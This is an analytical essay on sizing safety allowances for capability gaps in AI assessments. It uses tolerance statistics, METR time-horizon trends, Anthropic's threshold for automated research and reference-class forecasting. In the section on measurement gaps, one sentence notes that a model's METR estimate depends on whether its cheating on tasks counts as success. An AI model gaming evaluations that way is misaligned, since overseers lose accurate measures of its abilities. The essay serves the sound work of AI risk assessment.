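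The method goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s. Nuclear engineers use it to set limits from computer simulations, running the simulation 59 times with varied inputs and taking the worst result. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity in the industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. Jyrkama and Pandey, in *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit*, call 59 a "very small number" of trials. That is true for a computer program, but a developer that observes two gaps a year would need almost 30 years to collect 59. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, give 299 runs for the 99th percentile at the same confidence, and the formula gives 2,995 for the 99.9th.

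Even 59 cases produce a crude answer. Hallee and Metzroth tried the method on a bell curve, whose 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 59 values was 2.313, about 41% too high. They recommended doing 153 runs and using the fourth-largest value, which cut the overshoot to about 21%. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that anyone who repeats the search has a non-negligible chance of getting a higher limit. For two independent sets of 59, the chance is exactly one half, since the largest of all 118 values is equally likely to be in either set. Each limit is still valid, because it has a 95% chance of lying above the 95th percentile, but two developers with equally good data could get quite different allowances.

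### Five invented gaps

A developer that assumes a shape for the distribution of gaps can set an allowance larger than the largest gap it has seen. Five invented gaps of 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x and 9x effective compute can illustrate the arithmetic.

Since multiples compound, it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 10 the gaps become 0.176, 0.301, 0.477, 0.699 and 0.954. Their mean, *m*, is 0.521, which corresponds to a gap of 3.3x. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.389. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of gaps because the mean came from the same data, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation, *s*, of 0.312, or a factor of about 2.

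If the logarithms follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the gaps themselves are lognormal. If the sample's *m* and *s* were also exactly right, 5% of the logarithms would exceed *m* + 1.645*s*. The allowance would then be 0.521 + 1.645 × 0.312 = 1.034 on the logarithmic scale, and 10 to the power 1.034 is about 11x.

That is too low, because five gaps give only rough estimates of the mean and the scatter. The predictive bound allows for both errors:

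*m* + *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The square root combines the variance of the next gap around the true mean with the variance of the sample mean around the true mean. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because *s* may be too small. For five gaps and a 5% chance, *t* is 2.132 instead of the normal distribution's 1.645. The allowance becomes 0.521 + 2.132 × 0.312 × 1.095 = 1.249, or about 18x. The Eurocodes, Europe's structural design codes, have a table of similar multipliers for small numbers of tests.

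If many developers each drew five independent gaps from a normal distribution and set their allowance at the predictive bound, the next gap would exceed the allowance in 5% of cases overall. But a developer whose five gaps happened to be small and close together would set its allowance much too low, and later gaps would exceed it far more than 5% of the time.

A tolerance bound protects against such unlucky samples. It equals *m* + *k* × *s*, with *k* large enough that, in 95% of samples, no more than 5% of future gaps exceed the bound. Young (2016), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, gives the exact formula for *k* when the data are independent draws from a normal distribution. The formula divides a percentile of the noncentral t distribution, a skewed form of Student's t, by √*n*. In Young's example of a machine that fills one-litre milk containers, a sample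 of 20 gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of all containers hold no more than 1.046 litres. For lognormal data, Young's software takes logarithms, computes the bound and converts it back, and the same procedure is used here.

For five observations, GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists *k* = 4.202, so the allowance is 0.521 + 4.202 × 0.312 = 1.831, or about 68x. Most of the increase comes from requiring 95% confidence. With the handbook's factors for 90% and 75% confidence, the same five gaps give allowances of 38x and 19x.

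Exact tables or software are the safest sources for *k*. Link (1985), in *An Equation for One-Sided Tolerance Limits for Normal Distributions*, found that a popular shortcut formula gives values of *k* that are too low for small samples, and proposed a corrected version. For five observations, the corrected formula gives a *k* of 4.88, which is too high and leads to an allowance of about 111x.

The choice between 18x and 68x depends on how long the allowance will stay in use. A developer that recalculates after every assessment can reasonably use the predictive bound, since it solves the calibration problem as stated, P(*G* > *a*) ≤ *p* for the next gap. A regulator that fixes one number for several years has more reason to want a tolerance bound, because an unlucky sample could make the allowance too small for every assessment until someone changed it.

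At a 0.1% chance the results are much further apart. Treating the sample estimates as exact gives 31x. The predictive bound, with *t* = 7.173, gives about 930x. The tolerance bound, with *k* = 7.501, gives about 720x, so the predictive bound is now the stricter of the two. The tolerance bound leaves out the worst 5% of samples, while the predictive bound includes them. If gaps exceeded the bound 2% of the time in those samples, that alone would account for the whole 0.1%.

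The first few additional gaps would lower the allowance most. If further gaps left the mean and standard deviation unchanged, the 95/95 allowance calculated with Young's factors would fall from 68x with five gaps to 27x with ten and 19x with twenty. It would not fall below 11x, however many gaps the developer collected.

### What the example takes for granted

All of this assumes that the gaps are in a common unit, but the public cases are not. An error in converting benchmark scores into effective compute can affect every gap in the same way. If the conversion halved every gap, it would also halve the allowance, and no test on the five numbers would reveal the error.

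The formulas also treat the gaps as independent. Suppose instead that all five come from one company's testers and any two have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If the next gap comes from the same testers and has the same correlation with the others, the 18x bound still holds. If it comes from a company with unrelated methods, the bound is too low. Sharing testers makes the five gaps more alike than gaps in general, so *s*² reflects only half the true variance. It also shifts their mean by an unknown amount, which raises the variance of the difference between the next gap and the sample mean from 1.2 to 1.6 times the true variance. Under the square root, 1.2 becomes 1.6/0.5 = 3.2, and the allowance rises from 18x to 51x.

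The assumption that the gaps are lognormal matters most. They could instead follow a power law, which has a heavier tail and in which the chance that a gap exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α) for any *x* above 1. The best-fitting α for the five gaps is 0.83, so each tenfold increase in size makes a gap about seven times rarer. The gaps are only 2.8 times as probable under the best-fitting lognormal as under the best-fitting power law, even though the lognormal has two adjustable parameters and the power law has one. That is too little evidence to reject the power law.

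A predictive bound exists for the power law as well. On the logarithmic scale it is

*n* × *m* × ((1/*p*)^(1/*n*) − 1)

provided that the gaps are independent. The table compares it with the lognormal results for the same five gaps.

| Accepted chance of exceedance | Lognormal, sample taken as the truth | Lognormal, predictive bound | Lognormal, tolerance bound (95% confidence) | Power law, predictive bound |
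|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.1x | 7.0x | 20x | 9.8x |
| 10% | 8.3x | 11x | 38x | 34x |
| 5% | 11x | 18x | 68x | 138x |
| 1% | 18x | 63x | 205x | about 8,800x |
| 0.1% | 31x | about 930x | about 720x | about 59 million x |

At 20%, the predictive bound is 7x under a lognormal and about 10x under a power law. At 5% the bounds are 18x and 138x, and at 0.1% they are 930x and 59 million, which differ by a factor of more than 60,000. No developer would adopt an allowance of 59 million, and there are probably limits on how far anyone can improve a finished model. But the five gaps contain no evidence of those limits, so estimating them would require knowledge of AI. The lognormal's 930x may look more reasonable because it is close to the thousandfold figure that Goemans and colleagues cite, but the match is a coincidence because the gaps are invented.

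### Why the centre is easier to learn than the tail

Every observation helps to locate the median, because half of all gaps lie on each side of it. Five independent gaps all fall on the same side only 6% of the time, so the median has a 94% chance of lying between the smallest and largest of the five, whatever the shape of the distribution. In the example, that range is 1.5x to 9x, which is wide but still informative. But there is only a 23% chance that any of the five lies above the 95th percentile. Most samples of this size therefore contain no gap from the top 5%, and any allowance for such gaps is an extrapolation from smaller ones.

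Even if the gaps follow a normal distribution, five of them give only a rough estimate of how large a rare gap could be. Each percentile equals the true mean plus *z* times the true standard deviation, where *z* is 0 at the median, 1.645 at the 5% level and 3.09 at the 0.1% level. An error in the standard deviation therefore doesn't affect the median, but it shifts the 0.1% level by about three times the size of the error. The five gaps have a sample standard deviation *s* of 0.312, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation of 0.19 to 0.90.

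One more case can therefore change the allowance a lot. The lognormal fit would produce a gap of 30x only about once in a thousand cases if its estimated parameters were exactly right. Adding such a case as the sixth would raise the typical gap from 3.3x to 4.8x, but it would raise the 5% predictive allowance from 18x to 53x. A sixth gap of 3.3x would instead lower the allowance to 13x. Missing cases also matter, since the other four gaps would have given an allowance of 10x if the 9x gap had stayed private.

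A developer can make up for a small sample by adding outside knowledge as a Bayesian prior, a distribution that expresses what the developer believed before seeing the data. Young's formulas treat the prior much like extra observations. If the developer gives its prior the weight of 15 more gaps, with the same mean and standard deviation as the five it has, the 95/95 allowance falls from 68x to 19x without any new gaps being observed. That may be legitimate if the prior rests on good evidence, but the prior would supply three quarters of the weight behind the answer.

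### Settling for 10% or 20%

A developer could fairly reply that an allowance does not need to hold 999 times in 1,000. It is one protection among several, and a gap that exceeds it does harm only if the model was already close to the threshold. If one assessment in ten finds a model that only just passes, a 10% chance that the gap exceeds the allowance adds about a 1% chance per assessment that a model crosses the threshold unnoticed. Models further from the threshold would add less.

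Aviation offers a precedent. Under the US rule on aircraft materials, eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), if the failure of a single load-bearing part would cost a component its structural integrity, the manufacturer must choose a design strength that the material reaches with 99% probability and 95% confidence. If other parts would safely take over the load, 90% probability is enough. Manufacturers may use a higher design strength if they test a specimen of each individual item before using it.

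How far the precedent applies depends on what other protection would remain if the allowance failed. If people can use a model only through the developer's service, the developer can add safeguards when somebody discovers a new capability, though some harm may already have occurred. The developer cannot add safeguards to a stolen copy, which is an argument for the stricter level. The aircraft rule also requires 95% confidence at both levels. A developer that cites it for a 10% target should therefore compare its allowance with the 38x tolerance bound in the example, because the 11x predictive bound does not provide that confidence.

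Small samples can at least support modest targets. If gaps are exchangeable, the next gap has a 20% chance of exceeding an allowance set at the largest of four past gaps, and a 10% chance if the allowance is set at the largest of nine. With the five invented gaps, the predictive bound for a 20% target is between 7x and 10x, whichever of the two shapes is right. For a 10% target it is between 11x and 34x, so the shape already matters. On the lognormal fit, the next gap would exceed Anthropic's old sixfold buffer about one time in four.

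An allowance set to a 10% or 20% target would fail often. Across 20 assessments a year, developers would expect two exceedances at a 10% target and four at a 20% target, compared with one at 5%. If the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in a given year is 88% at the 10% target and 99% at the 20% target. Few of these need cause harm at first, but a model line that keeps improving must eventually come close to a threshold, where an exceedance could be harmful.

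It also takes time to show that an allowance meets its target. To be 95% confident that the chance of the gap exceeding the allowance is below 20%, a developer needs 14 independent assessments in a row in which it doesn't. For 10%, the developer needs 29. At two assessments a year, that takes 7 years or 14.5 years, and the calculation is valid only if the chance stays the same throughout.

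## What happens to the sample when the pace of progress changes?

A change of pace makes the usable sample smaller, because gaps from before the change no longer show how large the next one is likely to be, and at first there are very few from after it. AI progress appears to have sped up in 2024 and, at Anthropic at least, again in late 2025. A developer that fits its allowance to every gap on record will therefore probably set it too low, but if it uses only the latest gaps, it will have almost no data.

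The stationarity assumption can hold while models keep improving. If ability doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8x in any six months, so past growth is a good guide to future growth. The assumption fails when the growth rate changes.

A developer can correct an old gap for a change in pace only if it recorded the growth in effective compute separately. Suppose it recorded a gap of 5x over six months in which effective compute grew 3x, so that everything else contributed about 1.7x. If the pace has since doubled, six months now bring 9x growth, and the gap would be 15x with everything else unchanged. An outsider who sees only the 5x can't make this correction.

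### One series, several growth rates

METR's time horizons are a well-documented case. METR estimates a doubling time by fitting an exponential trend to the horizons of successive models. In January 2026 it published doubling times for three starting dates, on both its old and its enlarged set of tasks. With a doubling time of *d* days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(182.6/*d*) in six months.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth in six months | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in six months |
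|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 1.9x | 196 days | 1.9x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 2.2x | 131 days (107 to 161) | 2.6x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 3.2x | 89 days | 4.2x |

On the new tasks, estimated growth over six months is 1.9x, 2.6x or 4.2x, depending only on the start date the analyst chooses. The confidence interval for the trend since 2023 corresponds to growth of 2.2x to 3.3x, which excludes the other two estimates. METR gave no interval for the trend since 2024. It had remeasured only 14 models, none from before 2023, so the trend since 2024 is based on fewer than 14.

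A long window gives a biased estimate if the pace has changed, and a short one gives a noisy estimate. Suppose effective compute grew ninefold a year for two years and then at double that pace, or 81-fold, for one. A straight line through the logarithms of all three years' scores would put the current pace only 26% above the old one. It would forecast 4x growth over the next six months instead of 9x. A line through the last year alone would be right on average, but its slope would have a standard error about five times as large, because it has a third as many scores and they span a third of the time. If the three-year line could pin down six months of growth to within a factor of 1.2, the one-year line would do so only to within a factor of 2.6, so the true 9x could come out anywhere between 3.5x and 23x. (This assumes evenly spaced scores with independent errors of equal size.)

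Underestimating growth is more dangerous than overestimating it. In METR's series, every later starting date gives faster growth, so the long window underestimates the current rate.

The record since the original paper shows how large that error can be. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon in March 2025, reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the trend might have sped up in 2024. At seven months per doubling, horizons would have grown 2.4x over the next nine months. According to METR (2026), they grew about 6x. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published that July, put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months, which would still have given only 4.8x. One of the original paper's main authors has warned that people overstate the precision of these measurements, so the 6x is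 rough too, but it would have to be about 2.5 times too high for the seven-month trend to have held.

Other measures also sped up. In July 2025, METR found horizons doubling every two to six months in mathematics contests, scientific questions and software, or growing between 2x and 8x in six months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its Capabilities Index accelerated by about 90% in April 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from 8 months to 4.7 months. That revision would have raised an allowance for six months of growth from 1.7x to 2.4x, and newer models then also exceeded the faster trend.

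### Revisions to the record

Some of the apparent change in pace comes from changes in measurement. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, estimated growth since 2024 rose from 3.2x to 4.2x per six months, even though both estimates used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new doubling time since 2023 falls within the old confidence interval, but this is only limited reassurance, because that interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap heavily.

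The March 2026 correction, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, worked in the opposite direction. According to METR, it affected earlier models less, so it also made the trend less steep. As a rough check, if it cut the newest model's horizon by 20% and didn't change that of a model released two years earlier, the 89-day doubling time would become about 92 days, and six months of growth would fall from 4.2x to 3.9x. That is a small change compared with the effect of choosing a different window.

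The lack of reliable measurements above 16 hours is a bigger problem. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 January tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. After adding an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR added no other model to the series for at least three months. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but its estimate depends on whether cheating counts as failure or success. The two estimates differ by more than 13 months of progress even at the 89-day pace, so the series could hardly have revealed a change of pace in mid-2026.

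### Why the pace changes

New training methods can change both the pace of progress and how much capability users can add to a finished model. Goemans and colleagues describe a shift in late 2024, when developers began putting far more resources into training after pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The resulting reasoning models gain much more from extra computation during use than earlier models did. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Records of post-release enhancement from 2023 would therefore be a poor guide to how much users can gain from extra computation today.

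AI systems now also help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised the evaluators. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and thezvi quotes METR's view that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

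The evidence for that share is mostly indirect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls and a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. If AI is the main cause, the pace could keep rising. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

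OpenAI's data on its own research suggest a more modest pace. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore grew 2.6x in seven months, equivalent to 2.3x in six. The 80% horizon on the same curves grew only 1.3x, because success falls less steeply with task length in October than in March. These are extrapolations from two points each, but they fit with Naam's objection that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

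The threat determines which of these growth rates an allowance should cover. An attacker who can try many times needs only an occasional success, so the growth rate at 50% success or below matters more than the rate at 80%.

Some apparent accelerations come from a change in the mix of companies. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 8x at an annual rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. The total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew. The same could happen in any capability series that follows whichever developer holds the record. If a faster-improving company took the lead, the frontier would speed up without any company changing pace, and an allowance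 fitted to one company's own gaps would still be valid for that company.

### Noticing a change in time

A change of pace takes months to show up in noisy measurements. If the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, new models would need about 160 days to reach twice the horizon predicted by the old trend, a gap about as large as the uncertainty METR gives for a single horizon estimate. If it fell from 131 days to 89, they would need nine months. An allowance meant to last six months would therefore have expired, or nearly expired, before the data clearly showed that it was too small. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not evaluate every important release.

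An analyst can look for a break sooner by fitting separate trends before and after every possible date and keeping the date that fits best. This increases the risk of false alarms, since random scatter will make some date look like a break. A standard 5% significance test doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the analyst chose the date before seeing the data.

It is also hard to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace. After a jump, growth returns to its old rate and the old allowance for growth becomes adequate again, but after a lasting change the allowance stays too small. The first one or two models look the same in both cases, so the difference can be seen only in later models.

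Developers can see those later models first. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models (known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4) between July and October 2026. A company that uses results from such models to update its allowance could react months before a regulator that has only the public series. The company would still have only a few models from the new period.

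### The fastest three generations

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the company's threshold for automated AI research if capabilities advance at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the higher of the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

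Using the fastest sustained rate protects against a baseline that is too slow. METR noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration it measured at Anthropic could be a return to an earlier pace. Requiring three generations also prevents one exceptional model from setting the baseline.

But three generations is a small sample, and the fastest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a company has scores for eight generations and progress was perfectly steady. The company measures the pace of each of the six stretches of three consecutive generations from the first and last scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of a quarter of the average gain per generation, the fastest stretch will appear, on average, over 20% faster than the true pace. If the standard deviation is half the average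 gain, it will appear over 40% faster. Progress would then have to reach about 2.5 times its true earlier pace in the first case, and 2.9 times in the second, before it counted as double.

A developer that assumes its fastest past pace will continue usually overestimates growth while the pace is steady. That error is useful for an allowance but dangerous for an alarm. The developer can still underestimate growth if the pace is rising.

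The baseline also gets older. Once AI contributes significantly to research, new generations cannot be used to measure the rate of progress without its help, so the company cannot enlarge this sample. The policy's footnote does not specify how long a generation is, so three generations could span a few months or a couple of years.

The first attempts to apply a factor of two have already led to disagreement. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's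 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More analysis of the same data may not resolve this, because METR's interval for the acceleration, 1.5x to 2.8x, spans the line. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against its policy.

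### The same argument about floods

Engineers who design dams and flood defences have had to decide how to use old records when conditions change. Traditionally, they take the largest flood of each year, fit a distribution to those maxima and read off the flow with, say, a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. This method assumes that the river will behave in the future as it did in the past. In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly and colleagues argued that human-caused climate change had altered rainfall and river flow so much that water planners should no longer assume this by default, and called for models whose probabilities change over time.

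Serinaldi and Kilsby replied in *Stationarity is undead* (2015) by re-examining three American rivers for which other researchers had fitted such changing models, and adding the uncertainty that the published estimates had left out. A model with a trend has more parameters to estimate from the same short record, and the trend has to hold for the whole life of the structure. Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that unless engineers know a definite mechanism that produces the trend, the more flexible model may not predict extreme floods any better and can give physically absurd results. When no such mechanism is known, they recommended keeping the stationary model and stating its uncertainty.

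Their objection applies to AI trends too. If an analyst fits the logarithms of evenly spaced scores with a curve that allows steady acceleration instead of a straight line, the standard error of the estimated current pace becomes about four times as large. If the straight line could estimate six months of growth to within a factor of 1.2, the curve could do so only to within a factor of about 2, so the estimate for a true 4.2x could be anywhere from 2x to almost 9x. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve to its horizons. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, small differences in them can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

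The advice to keep the simpler model has a weakness here. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate rises over time. The exponential trend was the simple, stationary choice, but it underestimated growth over the next nine months by a factor of about 2.5. METR's series also starts with models from 2019, whereas river engineers often have many decades of annual maxima.

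The use of AI for research is a possible mechanism for changes in the pace of progress, but no established law connects the two. METR reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. The flood debate therefore supports a compromise in which an analyst keeps the simple exponential but counts the choice of window as part of the uncertainty. On METR's January figures, that means planning for anything from 1.9x to 4.2x.

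### Allowances that adjust themselves

Some statistical methods avoid modelling the change and react to mistakes instead. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès proposed one that a developer could apply to allowances. The developer starts with a target chance of exceedance *p* and sizes each allowance for a working chance *q*, which it updates after each assessment:

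*q*(next) = *q* + γ(*p* − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the gap exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not, and γ sets how strongly the method reacts. When the gap exceeds the allowance, *q* falls, which makes the next allowance larger. Otherwise *q* rises slightly.

The guarantee requires no stationarity. Over *T* assessments, the share of exceedances will differ from *p* by at most

(max(*q*₁, 1 − *q*₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

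where *q*₁ is the starting value, however the gaps change over time. But with few assessments the bound is too loose to help. For a 10% target, a starting value of 10% and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/*T*. The developer would need 380 assessments to be sure of coming within five percentage points of its target. At two assessments a year, that takes 190 years.

A larger γ shortens the wait, but the allowances become impractical. With γ = 0.5, the same developer would need 56 assessments, or 28 years. But after a single exceedance, *q* would fall to −35%, and the method would require an unlimited allowance for at least the next seven assessments, or three and a half years, during which no model could pass.

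The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, not the next assessment. Exceedances can cluster just after a change of pace, when a model near the threshold is most likely to cross it unnoticed. The method can't adjust for a gap that nobody has discovered, so if users take a year to find an ability, the allowance would be too small until then.

A simpler option is to give old gaps less weight. If a gap's weight halves after every two assessments, the old pace loses its influence fairly quickly. But even an endless record then provides only about as much information as six equally weighted gaps, and with six past gaps the next one still has a one-in-seven chance of being the largest yet.

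## Which past cases count as comparable?

No set of past cases is both large enough to calibrate an allowance and similar enough to the next AI assessment. A developer's own record is the most similar, but it contains only a few cases. Other technologies supply thousands of forecasts to check, but they are forecasts of prices. Combining a small group of cases with a larger one works reasonably well for estimating a typical gap but is much less reliable for very rare gaps. Bank regulators let banks try combining cases this way for about a decade and then withdrew permission.

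### One case, several probabilities

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, explain the reference class problem with the example of a rodeo where only ten of the thousand people attending have paid. Ten of the thousand are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian former boy scout, sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. Canadian scouts are the narrowest group and the natural one to use, but they provide no estimate because Alfred is the only one there.

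Some philosophers treat the problem as a flaw in theories that define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects theories that define probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency, at least in the versions that tell us anything useful. He holds that a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the probability that Alfred paid" is incomplete until we say what we are taking as given. This removes the puzzle about what the probability really is, but it doesn't tell anyone which condition to use when they have to act.

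An AI developer faces the same difficulty. Suppose its next model is strong at hacking, and the developer wants to know the chance that the assessment gap will exceed 6x. In this invented example, the gap exceeded 6x in one of the developer's own five past assessments, three of ten cyber assessments across the industry, and two of forty assessments of all kinds. The estimated chance is therefore 20%, 30% or 5%, depending on which cases count as comparable, and an allowance that looks generous at 5% looks reckless at 30%.

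Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about people who make many predictions. If two forecasters disagree about a large number of cases, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose one puts the chance of exceeding an allowance at 5% and the other at 20%. After 50 independent assessments, we could side with the second forecaster if at least six gaps had exceeded the allowance, and with the first otherwise. We would pick the wrong one less than 5% of the time. A regulator that saw every developer's assessments might collect 50 in a few years, but a single developer would need decades. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single prediction.

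### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they needed 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to remember how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

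Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells this story to introduce reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution, without trying to predict which particular things will go wrong. The class has to be broad enough to support statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one.

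Transport projects show how much the choice of comparison class matters. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, so the expected overrun for a railway tunnel depends on whether it is classed as rail or as a tunnel. Flyvbjerg also found that the errors did not average out to zero and had not shrunk in 70 years, which suggests bias, either from optimism or from planners who deliberately understated costs to win approval. British planners now add a percentage based on past overruns to their cost estimates. This "uplift" is very similar to an allowance. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the uplifts in official guidance came from reference class forecasts.

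Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the trade-off with the example of a publisher forecasting a new book's sales. All hardback novels are a large but mixed class. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

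Kahneman and Tversky also suggested enlarging the class by changing the quantity being forecast. The cost of developing a new product is hard to compare across industries, but the percentage by which it exceeds its budget is easier to compare because it depends on how realistic the planners were. This is a good argument for studying assessment gaps, meaning how far testers fall short of what a model can do. Writing malicious code and planning a chemical synthesis are very different abilities, but the gaps in assessing them may depend on things the two assessments share, such as the time allowed and the quality of the tools. However, Kahneman and Tversky had not tested their procedures systematically, and Flyvbjerg concedes that it is harder to find a class for an unfamiliar technology and that the outside view can miss results more extreme than any precedent.

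### Five possible classes for an AI allowance

The developer's own earlier models are the closest match. The same people test them, often with the same tools and against the same threshold, so a testing habit that hid an ability last time may well hide one again, and its effect will show up in the record. But a developer produces perhaps two usable gaps a year, and its record omits mistakes it has not yet made or discovered. If a company has never seen an outsider triple the score of one of its models, for example, its record contains no such case, even if a competitor's does.

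A comparison class of all frontier models includes competitors' mistakes and has a few dozen cases. But it mixes companies that test for weeks with companies that test for days, and it combines results measured in units that can't be converted into one another. Most public comparisons concern puzzle games and software, so adding a company's weapons tests to that class would increase the number of cases without adding much information about weapons.

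Comparing cases within one risk domain, such as hacking, keeps the threat and the tasks similar across companies, as well as the reasons a system outperforms its underlying model. Goemans and colleagues explain that a hacking system does so partly because it has better tools for recognising vulnerabilities and partly because it can spend more computation on trying many exploits. A chemistry system can't quickly try thousands of syntheses, so the gap between system and model may follow a different pattern. Using one domain also leaves a smaller sample, and for biology or chemistry there may be almost no cases.

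An analyst could instead group cases by the kind of enhancement, such as access to tools or more computation during use. The analyst could then combine evidence from many domains and, knowing what an attacker has, leave out the kinds that the attacker can't use. But real attackers combine several kinds, and the gain from a combination can be quite different from the gain from each kind alone. This approach also requires someone to identify each kind of enhancement before it matters.

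Other technologies offer by far the most data. Engineers and economists have decades of prices for solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals, and can check how well past trends predicted later ones. These records can inform estimates of capability growth. But a solar panel has no equivalent of an ability that its testers failed to bring out, so the records are no help with elicitation shortfall and very little with post-release enhancement.

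A developer that can choose its class after it knows its model's score can choose the one that gives the smallest allowance. The planners Flyvbjerg studied, who understated costs to win approval, had a similar motive. The developer should therefore choose the class before it knows the score, preferably with someone else's agreement. For exceptions, the Edinburgh report sensibly suggests that a planner who expects a lower risk than the class implies should have robust and clear evidence.

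### An early attempt at an AI class

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first serious attempt to collect past enhancements and express them in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to improve its score as much as the enhancement did.

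One past case concerns a verifier, a model that rates another model's answers to mathematics problems. Researchers trained it on human judgements of each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and the share of problems solved rose by about 8 percentage points. On the same test, about 200 times as much training computation had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, a gain of 8 points matches the gain from about 8 times as much training computation (200^(8/20)).

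They found estimates for 14 enhancements. Most gains were larger than 5x, and some exceeded 20x.

Of the 14 enhancements in the survey, 13 gained clearly more than 6x, the size of Anthropic's first buffer, on at least one benchmark. The survey is also the source of the thousandfold figure for specialised data that Goemans and colleagues cite. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training computation.

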